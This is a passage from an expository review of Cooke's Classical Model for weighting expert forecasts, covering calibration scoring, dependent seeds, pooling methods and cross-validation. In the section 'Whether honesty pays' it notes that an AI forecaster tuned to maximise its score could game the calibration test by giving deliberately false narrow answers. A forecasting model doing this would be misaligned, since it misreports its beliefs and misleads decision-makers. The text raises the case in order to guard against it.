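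Nane and Cooke also object that the interval score lets a narrow range make up for poor calibration. If the truth is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an honest 90% range has an expected score of 0.95. An expert who claims a 40% chance that the truth is exactly 0.5 has a better (lower) expected score of 0.83. But this comparison seems a little unfair, because the penalty for a miss depends on the probability the expert claims. When every forecaster has to give a 90% range, as in the Classical Model, the honest range has the best expected score.

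Their own proposal adapts the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which measures the gap between a forecast distribution and the outcome. They first replace each true answer with *v*, the probability the forecaster gave to values below it. This removes the units and makes the score v² − v + 1/3. The score is lowest, and therefore best, when the true answer is the forecaster's median, and it rises smoothly toward either end of the distribution. They derive the exact distribution of the sum of the scores over all the seed questions, so their test needs no chi-square approximation.

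However, the formula gives the same result for 0.4 as for 0.6, so the test cannot detect a forecaster whose medians are always too high or too low. Suppose all twenty true answers fell at the 40th percentile of a forecaster's distributions. The forecaster would get a nearly perfect score on the CRPS test but a score of about one in two million in the Classical Model. This is a serious defect for long-range forecasts, because an analyst would particularly want to catch a consistent bias in one direction.

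Rongen and colleagues compared five such tests on the same 49 studies and on simulated experts with known biases. The Anderson–Darling test, which uses the exact position of each true answer and gives extra weight to the extremes, behaved much like the chi-square test. Two other tests were less sensitive to overconfidence. Any test that uses positions within a bin depends on how the analyst fills in the distribution between the quantiles. Rongen and colleagues removed some of the experts' quantiles and tried two methods of reconstructing them, but neither worked well.

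Another option is to reward medians that are close to the truth. Cooke (2008) reports that this gave the combined forecast better medians but made it less well calibrated or informative. Nane and Cooke found only a weak relationship between accurate medians and good calibration. So the bins are a defensible way to test whether a forecaster knows how uncertain to be. If a policy depends on avoiding very large errors, though, the analyst should also report how far the misses fell outside the ranges.

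### The number of seeds

The same shares give a lower score when there are more seeds. B's shares of 20, 30, 30 and 20% give a score of 0.10 with ten seeds, 0.006 with twenty and 0.00002 with forty. This is reasonable, since these shares are stronger evidence of overconfidence when they come from more seeds, but it becomes awkward with the hundreds of seeds that an AI forecaster can answer.

A forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the truth 84% of the time, with misses equally common above and below the range, would be doing well for a human expert. Those shares give a score of 0.63 with 50 seed questions but 0.0006 with 500, although the forecaster is no worse. No real forecaster is exactly calibrated, so they would all score near zero with enough seed questions.

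To compare two studies with different numbers of seeds, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* recommends leaving the shares unchanged and using the smaller number of seeds as *N* in the formula for both. Standard software for the Classical Model has a setting for this, called calibration power. Hanea and Nane advise against using it except to compare studies. An analyst with 500 seeds may still need it, and should then choose *N* before seeing any scores, to avoid picking the value that favors a preferred forecaster.

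The formula also assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* defends this assumption by treating independence as a requirement the experts should meet. It argues that an expert who would widen their later ranges after seeing the first few answers is still learning, and that a decision-maker wants experts who don't need to learn from the seed questions.

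Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* that this demand is unreasonable when seeds share causes. Even an expert with exactly the right probability for each seed will tend to miss several together if something unexpected affects them all. In a simulation with 100 strongly related seeds, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

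Calleo corrects for this by replacing *N* with the effective number of seeds, meaning the number of independent seeds that would carry as much evidence. In three published studies of political violence, terrorism, and oil and growth, sets of 18 to 21 seeds had effective numbers of about 11 to 13. If B's twenty glaciers had an effective number of twelve, B's score would be 0.06 instead of 0.006. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, the effective number cannot exceed about 15, however many are added.

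The effective number is hard to estimate from one set of outcomes. If most glaciers shrank more than the forecasters expected, an unusual event may have affected all the glaciers, or the forecasters may share a bias. Calleo's estimates for the study with 21 seeds ranged from 8 to 15 under different reasonable assumptions. More accurate scores also don't necessarily improve the combined forecast. In Calleo's simulations, weights based on the corrected scores did about as well as the usual weights or slightly worse.

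### Whether honesty pays

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the Classical Model gives experts an incentive to report their beliefs honestly on each question. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out a proof that the model is strictly proper in a limited sense. The proof covers the product of the calibration and information scores, with a cut-off below which a forecaster gets nothing. As the number of seeds grows without limit, forecasters maximize their expected score only if their stated probabilities match their beliefs on average over the whole set. The proof assumes that forecasters regard the seeds as independent and think each seed has the same chance of falling in a given bin.

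These conditions leave room for manipulation. C's ranges are so wide that none of them misses, which lowers its calibration score. If it gave quantiles of 97, 98 and 99 for one glacier and 1, 2 and 3 for another, while expecting both to be near 50, it would have one miss on each side. Its calibration score would rise from 0.24 to between 0.97 and 1, depending on how the other eighteen answers split around the median. Its information score would rise from 0.04 to 0.37 because the two new ranges are so narrow. C would then have a higher information score than A and about as good a calibration score, despite giving two answers it believed to be false.

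A human expert would probably be embarrassed to do this, but a company that tunes an AI forecaster to maximize the score might produce something similar without intending to. The analyst can guard against it by looking at individual answers and mixing seeds and targets so the forecaster cannot easily tell them apart.

A rule that scores each question separately would remove this incentive, but Nane and Cooke argue that rewarding honesty is different from rewarding quality. Their example is an expert who gives a probability of one half for heads on each of 100 coin tosses. Under the Brier score, 100 heads would earn this expert the same total as 50 heads and 50 tails, even though 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the probabilities were wrong. A test on all 100 tosses together would detect the error. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that their unit-free version of CRPS isn't a proper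 scoring rule either.

### Yes-or-no questions

Many of the seed questions available for AI forecasters are about whether something will happen, so there are no quantiles to score. The simplest approach is to average the Brier or log scores over all the questions, but the average mixes calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, as another example from Nane and Cooke shows.

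Two experts each forecast rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten probabilities (5%, 15%, and so on up to 95%) on 100 days. The first expert is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5 of the days given 5%, 15 of the days given 15%, and so on. For the second expert, it rains on 1% of the days given any probability below 50% and on 99% of the days given any probability above 50%. The second expert is badly calibrated but has a better average Brier score, 0.09 compared with the first expert's 0.17, in the form of the score where 0 is best and 1 is worst.

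Nane and Cooke present this as a weakness of the score, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right to prefer the second expert, who almost always knows whether it will rain. The first expert is more useful to someone who needs to know whether a 5% risk is really 5%, as a government planning for a rare disaster often does.

The analyst can separate the two qualities by grouping the forecasts by stated probability and comparing that probability with how often the events in each group happened. Cooke gives the formula. For the second expert, 0.078 of the Brier score comes from poor calibration and 0.010 from the remaining uncertainty about which days will be wet. The first expert's whole score of 0.17 comes from the remaining uncertainty. Log scores can also set the weights for a panel of language models. They divide in the same way, and their calibration part uses the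 same relative information as T.

The Classical Model has a version for yes-or-no questions, with a calibration test based on these groups. Hanea and Nane say that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seeds. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time. By a rough calculation, the analyst would need about 45 questions with a forecast of 10% before a test on that group alone gave a p-value below 0.05. Checking ten different probabilities this closely would take several hundred questions.

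## Turning scores into weights and a combined forecast

To get a single forecast of the target, the Classical Model multiplies each forecaster's calibration score by its information score. A forecaster's weight is its product divided by the sum of all forecasters' products, except that a forecaster whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets a weight of zero.

With a cut-off low enough to keep all three forecasters in the glacier example, the products are:

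- A: 1 × 0.226 = 0.226
- B: 0.006 × 1.15 = 0.0069
- C: 0.24 × 0.037 = 0.0088

They add up to 0.242, so A gets about 93.5% of the weight, B 3% and C 3.5%. B is five times as informative as A but has almost no influence, because its ranges missed eight of the twenty answers.

### Why one forecaster often takes nearly all the weight

Cooke and Goossens explain that calibration dominates the product because it is a "fast" function and information a "slow" one. A few extra misses can make a calibration score a hundred times smaller, while halving the width of every range adds only about 0.6 to an information score. If B's calibration score stayed the same, B would need an information score of about 38 to match A's product, which would mean making its ranges roughly 500 quadrillion times narrower without missing any more answers.

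The weights deliberately depend more on calibration than on information, since otherwise a forecaster could make up for poor calibration by claiming more certainty. Information mainly affects the relative weights of forecasters that are about equally well calibrated. But human experts' calibration scores usually differ by several orders of magnitude, so the best-calibrated expert tends to get most of the weight. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert got all of it.

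People who commission studies often object to giving an expert no weight. Cooke and Goossens suggest replying that the other experts had already contributed what that expert knows, and that experts with no weight show their value when the result holds up after a panel member is removed. The first part of this reply is too generous to the method, because an expert's low weight has nothing to do with whether the others already know what that expert knows.

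### Choosing the cut-off

The proof that the scoring rule rewards honesty requires a cut-off but does not give its value. De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, lists three common choices: a conventional threshold such as 0.05, a value low enough to include everyone, or the value that gives the combined forecast the best score.

For the third option, the analyst treats the combination as another expert. The combined distribution has 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for every seed, so the analyst can score its calibration and information too. The analyst tries each possible cut-off, removing the worst-calibrated forecaster first, then the next worst, and keeps the combination with the highest product of the two scores.

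In the glacier example, suppose the two answers outside A's range were 15 and 85. All possible combinations then have a calibration score of 1, and only their information scores differ. The product of the two scores is 0.215 for all three forecasters, 0.212 for A and C, and 0.226 for A alone, so this rule gives A all the weight. A threshold of 0.05 would remove only B, leaving A with 96% of the weight and C with 4%.

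Cooke and Goossens considered choosing whichever weights gave the combination the best score, even if they didn't follow the experts' own scores. On real data, the resulting weights often bore little relation to how well each expert had done. Experts would also have a reason to distort their answers if their influence depended on how those answers combined with everyone else's.

The cut-off rule avoids this, but it can make the weights unstable. In the Dutch property study mentioned earlier, the best-calibrated of five experts received all the weight. Combining that expert with the third-best would have scored higher, but under the rule the analysts could not include the third-best without the second-best. When Cooke and Goossens removed the sixteen seeds one at a time, eight of the removals swapped the ranks of the second and third experts, which allowed the better combination and changed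 the forecast substantially.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, recalculated the weights from a 2018 ice sheet panel with 20 experts and 16 seeds, using every possible set of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out.

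Larger panels may help. De Nooy removed one expert at a time from each of 49 studies and found that the calibration score of the performance-weighted combination hardly changed in panels of 21 or more. But the weights can change even when the score is stable, and few of the studies had panels that large.

### One weight per forecaster, or one per question

The weights so far are global, meaning each forecaster keeps the same weight on every question. Item weights instead use the information score for the question at hand rather than the average, while the calibration score still comes from all the seeds. The analyst can calculate item weights for a target too, because an information score does not depend on the true answer.

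Item weights let forecasters raise or lower their own influence on each question. Suppose C, which usually gives a range of 10 to 90, gives 45, 50 and 55 for one glacier. Its information score on that question is 1.76, and its weight there rises from 3.5% to 64%. This is useful if C knows more about that glacier. If C is wrong about how much it knows, the combined forecast becomes overconfident, and the problem can't be seen in C's calibration score because C earned that score with very wide ranges.

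Cooke and Goossens have only anecdotal evidence that item weights work better as experts get more training in stating probabilities. They use global weights unless item weights perform much better on the seed questions. Global weights also seem the right default for an AI forecaster, at least until the analyst has checked that its narrower ranges contain the truth as often as its wider ones.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

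Once the weights are set, the Classical Model combines the forecasts in a linear pool. For any value *x*, the pool's probability that the truth is at or below *x* is the weighted average of the forecasters' probabilities:

P(truth ≤ x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

Here *w* is a forecaster's weight and *F*(*x*) is the probability it assigns to values up to *x*. The analyst then finds the values at which the combined probability reaches 5%, 50% and 95%.

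A simpler method is to average the forecasters' 5% quantiles, then their medians, then their 95% quantiles. For A, B and C, the choice of method makes little difference because they share a median. The linear pool's 90% range is 19 to 81, and the weighted average of the quantiles gives 20 to 80.

The choice between averaging quantiles and using a linear pool matters a great deal when forecasters disagree about where the truth lies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi give the example of one expert with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging the quantiles with equal weights gives 5 to 6, a range as narrow as either expert's that overlaps with neither. If their medians are 0.5 and 10.5, the linear pool's 90% range runs from just above 0 to just below 11, with a probability of less than 1% between 5 and 6. One expert might expect an ice sheet to stay stable, for example,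 while the other expects it to collapse. Averaging their quantiles would then give a 90% probability to a partial collapse that neither thinks likely.

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) shows that this is a general property. With equal weights, the variance of the linear pool is the average of the experts' variances plus the variance of their means, so disagreement makes the pool wider. The variance of the averaged quantiles never exceeds the average of the experts' variances, and it does not depend on how far apart their means are. If the second expert's range were 100 to 101, the averaged range would be 50 to 51, still one unit wide.

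Cooke then compared the two methods on 49 studies, using equal weights for both. The calibration score was below 0.05 in 28 studies for the quantile average and in 2 for the linear pool. In a study of oil emissions and prices, the linear pool scored 0.88 and the quantile average about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The quantile average was roughly twice as informative on average, but this is not much of an advantage if its ranges are too narrow. It was sometimes both better calibrated and more informative. In a study of food prices after Brexit, its calibration score was 0.71, and the linear pool's was 0.11.

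Averaging quantiles remains popular. Cooke mentions that the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' predictions, adopted it. The method doesn't require the analyst to fill in a distribution between the stated quantiles. Another serious argument for it is that the linear pool can be too wide.

Suppose two calibrated forecasters start with the same rough estimate, and each then sees a different measurement that is as uncertain as that estimate. Each gives a forecast with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average of their central estimates draws on both measurements, so its typical error is about 8.7 cm. Averaging their quantiles gives a standard deviation of 10 cm, which is too cautious, and the linear pool is even more cautious, at about 11.2 cm.

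Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, prove that averaging quantiles gives a forecast with the same mean as averaging probabilities (the linear pool), but always with a lower variance. In their tests on professional economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better when the linear pool was underconfident, as one would expect, but also when it was overconfident.

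These results may differ from Cooke's partly because the forecasters and questions differ. Yu, Taylor and Meng explain in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining* that averaging quantiles can help when individual forecasts are too wide, and averaging probabilities can help when they are too narrow. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies gave ranges that were too narrow, and averaging their probabilities partly corrects for this by counting their disagreement as uncertainty. Economists who forecast the same few series every quarter are also less likely to hold views as far apart as stability and collapse.

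For forecasts of Covid deaths, Yu and colleagues found that the linear pool and the quantile average each worked better in some parts of the distribution. On a graph of cumulative probability, a linear pool averages the forecasters' curves vertically and a quantile average averages them horizontally. Their compromise, radial averaging, averages along slanted lines whose angle changes gradually across the graph. But the analyst has to choose the angles from past results, and twenty seed questions are hardly enough for that. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes another compromise, taking the median of the experts' probabilities at each value instead of the mean, and shows that this improves calibration if the experts are independent and well calibrated. Human panels are rarely well calibrated, and AI forecasters that share an underlying model may not be independent.

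The choice matters even if the decision-maker wants only a best guess. Across the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that the median of the equally weighted linear pool was 29% closer to the truth, in aggregate, than the average of the experts' medians. One reason may be that a single extreme expert can move an average a long way. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (2026), Cooke finds that the errors in experts' point forecasts seem to be extreme so often that their average may not converge as more forecasts are added.

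For a target in 2100, the linear pool seems the safer default, because long-range forecasters may hold incompatible views of how the world works, and a decision-maker needs to see that disagreement. An analyst who suspects the pool is too wide can score both combinations on the seed questions.

### When the seeds share a cause

All these weights depend on calibration scores that treat the seeds as independent, but the twenty glaciers probably are not. For example, if the ocean around Greenland warmed more between 1950 and 2020 than published records suggest, even a calibrated forecaster would look wrong on many of the glaciers at once.

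Calleo calculates the effective number of seeds by dividing the actual number by the design effect, a term from survey statistics. The design effect compares how much the shares of true answers in the four bins would vary for a calibrated forecaster with how much they would vary if the seeds were independent. With a design effect of 2, twenty seeds count as ten.

The design effect depends on the residual correlation between seeds. If the true answer for one glacier falls at the 80th percentile of a forecaster's distribution, the residual correlation measures how strongly this suggests that the next answer will also fall high. If every pair of *N* seeds has the same residual correlation *ρ*, Calleo's formulas imply that

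1 + 0.27(N − 1)ρ ≤ design effect ≤ 1 + (N − 1)ρ.

For twenty seeds with a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is therefore between 2.3 and 5.8. Adding seeds eventually stops helping because even the lower limit of the design effect grows almost in proportion to *N*, so the effective number of seeds can never exceed about 3.7/*ρ*. This gives the ceiling of about 15 for a correlation of 0.25, and about 7 for a correlation of 0.5.

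More seeds can make the uncorrected score more misleading, because the test counts each one as independent evidence. In the simulation, the share of perfectly calibrated experts who scored below 0.05 rose from 14% with ten seeds to 39% with thirty, 57% with fifty and 68% with a hundred. The hundred seeds provided only about as much evidence as thirteen independent ones. This is a particular risk with AI forecasters, because an analyst can easily ask them hundreds of questions about the same few events.

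The uncorrected score also penalizes some calibrated experts more than others. An expert who knows little about the common cause is surprised by it on every seed, while a better-informed expert anticipates part of it. In simulated panels of eight experts with twenty strongly related seeds, about a quarter of the calibrated but poorly informed experts scored below 0.05. Calleo's corrected score reduced that share to 9%.

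The simplest correction is to divide T by the design effect before converting it into a p-value. The calibration power setting does the same calculation, so the design effect gives analysts a principled way to choose it. Cooke and Goossens made a similar correction by judgment for a study of Dutch dikes. The study's 47 true answers included repeated measurements from the same stations, so they counted them as 10 when comparing the experts with those in other studies.

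### How far the correction moves the weights

Calleo recalculated 45 studies with a range of assumed design effects to see how much published results might depend on independence. About 75% of the 453 experts originally scored below 0.05. With a design effect of 2, that fell to 53%. The weights changed less, because the best-calibrated expert usually remained the best. But a design effect of only 1.25 moved more than 5% of the total weight in 29% of the studies, and as much as a third of the total weight in one study. With a design effect of 2, more than 5% of the weight moved in 44% of the studies, and the expert with the most weight changed in 9%.

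Calleo estimated the design effect from the data for the three studies whose 18 to 21 seeds carried only about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Their seeds covered the same kinds of quantity in different regions and periods, so Calleo assumed that seeds sharing more of these features were more closely related. The adjustment lowered the leading expert's weight from 98% to 85% in the study of political violence and from 86% to 78% in the study of terrorism and conflict. In the study of oil and growth, it lowered one expert's weight from 100% to 83.5% and gave the rest to another expert, but the first expert's weight returned to 100% when Calleo treated only seeds about the same region as related.

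The analyst cannot tell from the data which version is right, because a surprise that affected every seed looks just like a bias in the expert. Calleo suggests using outside evidence, such as earlier records of the same quantities. For the glaciers, the analyst could check how often they advanced or retreated together in earlier decades.

The glacier example is more sensitive than most of these studies. A design effect of 2 halves B's T from 12.4 to 6.2 and C's from 4.2 to 2.1, while A's remains zero. B's calibration score rises from 0.006 to 0.10 and C's from 0.24 to 0.55. The new products are 0.226, 0.116 and 0.020, so the weights become 62% for A, 32% for B and 6% for C. The change is even larger if the analyst chooses the cut-off by scoring the combination. That rule originally gave A all the weight, but all three combined now score 0.31 and A alone scores 0.23, so B's weight rises from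 zero to 32%.

Suppose we want the probability that the ice sheets will add more than one meter to sea level by 2100. A gives 5%, B 50% and C 20%. For a single event like this, the linear pool is the weighted average of the three probabilities.

| Design effect | Effective number of seeds | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 93.5% | 3% | 3.5% | 7% |
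| 1.5 | 13 | 79% | 16% | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | 10 | 62% | 32% | 6% | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 42% | 53% | 5% | 29% |

The last row shows a weakness in the weighting formula. When the evidence is weaker, the weights move toward whoever has the narrowest ranges, though one might expect them to move toward equality, which would give a combined probability of 25%. If the seeds provided no evidence, every calibration score would be 1 and B would get 81% of the weight just because its ranges are the narrowest.

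This may help explain why Calleo's correction did not improve the combined forecasts in simulations. In a panel where half the experts were badly calibrated and none were excluded, the correction raised those experts' total weight from 19% to 26%. So it is more useful for judging how much we can learn about each forecaster from the seeds than for setting weights. Calleo recommends reporting the corrected weights alongside the usual ones as a sensitivity analysis.

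The analyst should therefore report 7% with a range of 7% to 29%, and explain which design effects seem plausible and why. They should choose these design effects before seeing the scores. In the early study of space debris, the analysts chose the effective number of seeds that gave the combination its best score, which Cooke and Goossens say they no longer do. If a government would build higher sea walls at a probability of 10% but not at 7%, its decision depends on how closely the twenty glaciers are related. More glaciers from the same coast would do little to resolve this, but seeds from Antarctica or a different period might.

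## Checking whether the weights help on held-out questions

To check whether the weights improve the three glacier forecasters' combined forecast, an analyst can compare its score with that of an equally weighted combination. Scoring both on the twenty glaciers favors the performance weights, because the analyst used the same twenty answers to set them.

Suppose ten forecasters are all perfectly calibrated and equally informative. Their calibration scores would still vary by chance, and the highest of the ten would average about 0.91. An analyst who gave that forecaster all the weight would report that high score, but the forecaster would average only about 0.5 on new questions. The usual way of choosing the cut-off makes this worse because it picks whichever combination did best on the seed questions.

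Cross-validation tests the weights on seed questions that were not used to set them. The analyst sets the weights on some of the seeds (the training set) and scores the resulting combination on the rest (the test set). With twenty glaciers, the analyst could use sixteen to set the weights and four to test them. The analyst then repeats this with other splits and averages the scores.

### What splitting costs

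Most studies have only about ten seeds, so splitting them leaves too few to set the weights, to test them, or both. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated a forecaster as overconfident as B, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This forecaster would outscore a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time with five seeds and 14% of the time with ten, so weights from a small training set will often favor the wrong forecaster.

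Small test sets make it hard to tell two combinations apart. Cooke estimates that distinguishing perfect calibration from overconfidence as severe as B's would take eight studies with five test questions each. If the overconfident ranges contained the truth 80% of the time, it would take 75 such studies, and Cooke says the difference between performance weights and equal weights is usually about this small.

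Small test sets also favor narrow forecasts. Most published comparisons use the combined score, which is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. With only a few questions, even a badly overconfident forecaster rarely gets a very low calibration score, so the information score counts for more. The table shows what would happen if A's probabilities were exactly right and B's ranges contained the truth 60% of the time. The average calibration scores come from Cooke's simulations, except those for two-question test sets, which follow from the formula.

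| Test questions | A's average calibration score | B's average calibration score | A's combined score | B's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 17 | about 0.4 | below 0.05 | about 0.10 | below 0.06 |

B wins with two, five or ten test questions and loses with seventeen. A combination can therefore win on a small test set partly because its ranges are too narrow.

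Another bias works against performance weights. The simplest kind of cross-validation leaves out one seed question at a time, and Cooke objects that this shifts weight toward the experts who got that question wrong. In his example, one expert gives heads a probability of 0.8, another gives it 0.2, and a coin lands heads five times and tails five times. If the weights depend on how well each expert's probabilities fit the tosses, both experts get the same weight and the combined probability of heads is 0.5. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 0.32. Leaving out one of the heads lowers the probability of heads by the same amount. Over all ten tosses, performance weights give the actual results a probability almost 90 times lower than equal weights do.

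Cooke seems right that this is unfair. On a new toss of a fair coin, the tilted combination would beat 0.5 half the time, but in this test it loses every time. He suspects a related bias when analysts split the seeds in half, because an expert who did unusually well on one half must have done worse on the other. Nobody had measured the size of that effect in real studies.

### The early disputes

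Clemen, who had questioned the model's incentives, was the first to test it on held-out questions. He left out one seed question at a time in 14 of the studies that Cooke and Goossens had collected, and performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of them. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in at least 9 of the 14 studies 21% of the time.

Later results conflicted. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, review two papers by Lin and Cheng that also left out one seed at a time. The first found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, and the second found no significant advantage in 40. Colson and Cooke say that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ from the published scores for the same studies, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their code against the standard software.

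Cooke responded to Clemen by taking 13 studies with at least sixteen seeds each, splitting each study's seeds in half, and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and the methods equally good, performance weights would win at least 20 about 0.5% of the time. The comparisons are not quite independent, because each study provides two of them.

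Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every possible split of each study's seeds (1,022 splits for a study with ten seeds and 131,070 for one with seventeen). Performance weights had the better combined score in 45 of 62 studies, and their typical score was more than twice that of equal weights. The median of the performance-weighted combination was also closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions all come from the same 62 sets of answers, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Some of the sets also share experts, because Eggstaff and colleagues divided the largest studies into parts to save computing time. Colson and Cooke removed the divided studies and the studies that were also in their own data, and performance weights had won in 31 of the remaining 40.

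### Thirty-three newer studies

Colson and Cooke used the same code, after correcting minor errors, on 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds. When the same seeds were used to set and test the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in every study except one on children's health insurance in Nebraska, and their combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. The advantage was much smaller on held-out seeds. In the table, the ratio is the geometric mean over the 33 studies, and the last column gives the probability of at least that many wins if the two methods were equally good.

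| Share of seeds used for training | Combined score, performance weights ÷ equal weights | Studies won by performance weights | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 22 | 4% |
| 30% | 1.25 | 20 | 15% |
| 50% | 1.28 | 22 | 4% |
| 70% | 1.38 | 26 | 0.07% |
| 80% | 1.44 | 26 | 0.07% |
| 90% | 1.53 | 25 | 0.2% |

Colson and Cooke prefer to train on 80% of the seeds, because the resulting weights are fairly stable and close to those the full study would use. They argue that taking a ratio cancels out the effect of a weaker test, so the rise from 1.22 to 1.53 must reflect better weights. The glacier example suggests that the effect does not cancel out entirely. Although neither forecaster changes, B's combined score goes from less than 0.6 times A's with seventeen test questions to about three times A's with two, which is the number left for testing when 80% of ten seeds go into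 training.

The separate scores for calibration and informativeness also give some reason for caution. With at least half the seed questions in training, the performance-weighted combination was about twice as informative as the equally weighted one. With 80% in training, its calibration score was only about 75% of the equally weighted combination's. So its whole advantage on held-out questions came from narrower forecasts.

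*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, again with 80% of the seed questions in the training set. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of them, and their typical combined score was 1.63 times that of equal weights. Their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights, which Cooke and colleagues call a modest penalty.

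The difference between average scores of 0.43 and 0.54 may be larger than it looks, because scores on two or three questions change slowly as forecasts get worse. By a rough calculation, we would expect an average of 0.43 if the 90% ranges missed the truth about a quarter of the time, and 0.54 if they missed about an eighth of the time. This assumes that the medians are unbiased and that the misses are evenly split between high and low. Someone who needs a usable central range may gladly accept the extra misses in exchange for ranges perhaps half as wide, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall might not.

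Cooke is an author of both papers, which is a reason to want independent tests of his method. Others can run these tests because the data are public.

### When equal weights did better

When 80% of the seed questions were used to set the performance weights, equal weights outscored them on the held-out questions in seven of the 33 studies. One of the seven was a panel on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. Performance weights did worst in a panel on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, where they scored 1.7 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set them but less than half as high on the held-out questions.

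Colson and Cooke found no clear relationship between the advantage on held-out questions and the number of experts or seeds. The best expert's calibration mattered more. The typical ratio was 1.54 in studies where that expert's calibration score was above 0.05 and 1.14 in the others. In the larger set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found ratios of 2.1 above a score of 0.5 and 1.2 below it. This comparison is somewhat circular because the best expert's score includes the held-out seeds, but the pattern makes sense, since weighting cannot help much if no expert on the panel performs well.

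Cooke describes such a panel, on repairing obstetric fistula (a childbirth injury). All eight experts scored poorly over the ten seeds. When he set the weights using only one or two seeds, performance weights beat equal weights in 21 of 55 cases. His explanation is that an expert may have done well on those one or two seeds, received most of the weight, and then done badly on the rest.

### Closer point forecasts

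Some decision-makers want only a best guess. The Classical Model does not reward medians for being close to the truth, but Cooke and colleagues checked whether its combinations had better medians, using 530 experts and 580 seed questions. They reported that performance weights improved on the simple average of the experts' medians by 65%, and that an equally weighted linear pool improved on it by 46%.

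The error of the simple average was typically 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted median and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted median, so the two medians reduced the error by 39% and 32% respectively. Counting every study equally, instead of every question, gives reductions of 38% and the 29% mentioned earlier.

Most of the gain came from asking experts for whole distributions and pooling them, which requires no seed questions. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

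Performance weights reduced the error of the equally weighted pool by about a further 12%. This is probably a little too favorable, because Cooke and colleagues measured it on the same seed questions that they used to set the weights. On the other hand, they had to leave out ten questions that the performance-weighted median got exactly right, because their formula would have divided by zero.

### Whether the differences between experts are luck

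Performance weights can help only if some experts are better than others. Under the random expert hypothesis, none are, and their scores differ only because of chance events such as fatigue, distraction or a lucky choice of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this hypothesis by scrambling the experts' answers within each panel.

With a panel of fifteen experts and ten seeds, a computer creates an artificial expert by picking one of the fifteen answers at random, separately for each seed. It creates the next from the remaining answers, and continues until the fifteenth gets whatever is left. Each seed still has the same fifteen answers, so the equally weighted combination does not change. But if one real expert was consistently good, that expert's answers are now spread across the panel.

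Scrambling can lower the average calibration score, as an example with two experts shows. Suppose one expert has no misses on ten seed questions, with five answers on each side of the median, and scores 0.55. The other has eight misses, four on each side, and scores almost zero, so their average is about 0.28. If scrambling gives each of them four misses, evenly split, both score 0.10. The average falls to 0.10 because neither set of answers now reflects consistent skill.

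Cooke and colleagues scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. If the hypothesis were true, the real panel's average calibration score should be above the median of its scrambled versions for about half the panels, and above 95% of them for two or three. It was above the median for 42 panels and above 95% of the scrambled versions for 20. They repeated the test with seven other measures, including each panel's best score, worst score and spread of scores. With the more sensitive of their two statistical tests, the probability of such results under the hypothesis was below one in 300,000 for every measure. They estimate that the hypothesis may still hold for about a fifth of the panels.

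This is strong evidence that the experts' scores differed by more than independent luck on each question would produce. But equal weights could be at least as good as performance weights even if the random expert hypothesis is false, contrary to what Cooke and colleagues argue. Suppose two experts both give ranges that are too narrow, and one usually guesses too low while the other usually guesses too high. One may consistently have fewer misses, but weighting them equally could still work better than giving that expert nearly all the weight, because their errors partly cancel.

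Scrambling also cannot separate skill from luck that affects several seeds at once. An expert who happened to guess correctly how much the ocean around Greenland had warmed might do well on most of the twenty glaciers. Scrambling would break up that run of good answers just as it breaks up real skill, so the luck would look like lasting skill in the test. Calleo found that the seeds in some studies are strongly related, so this kind of luck may explain part of the result.

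### The case against weighting

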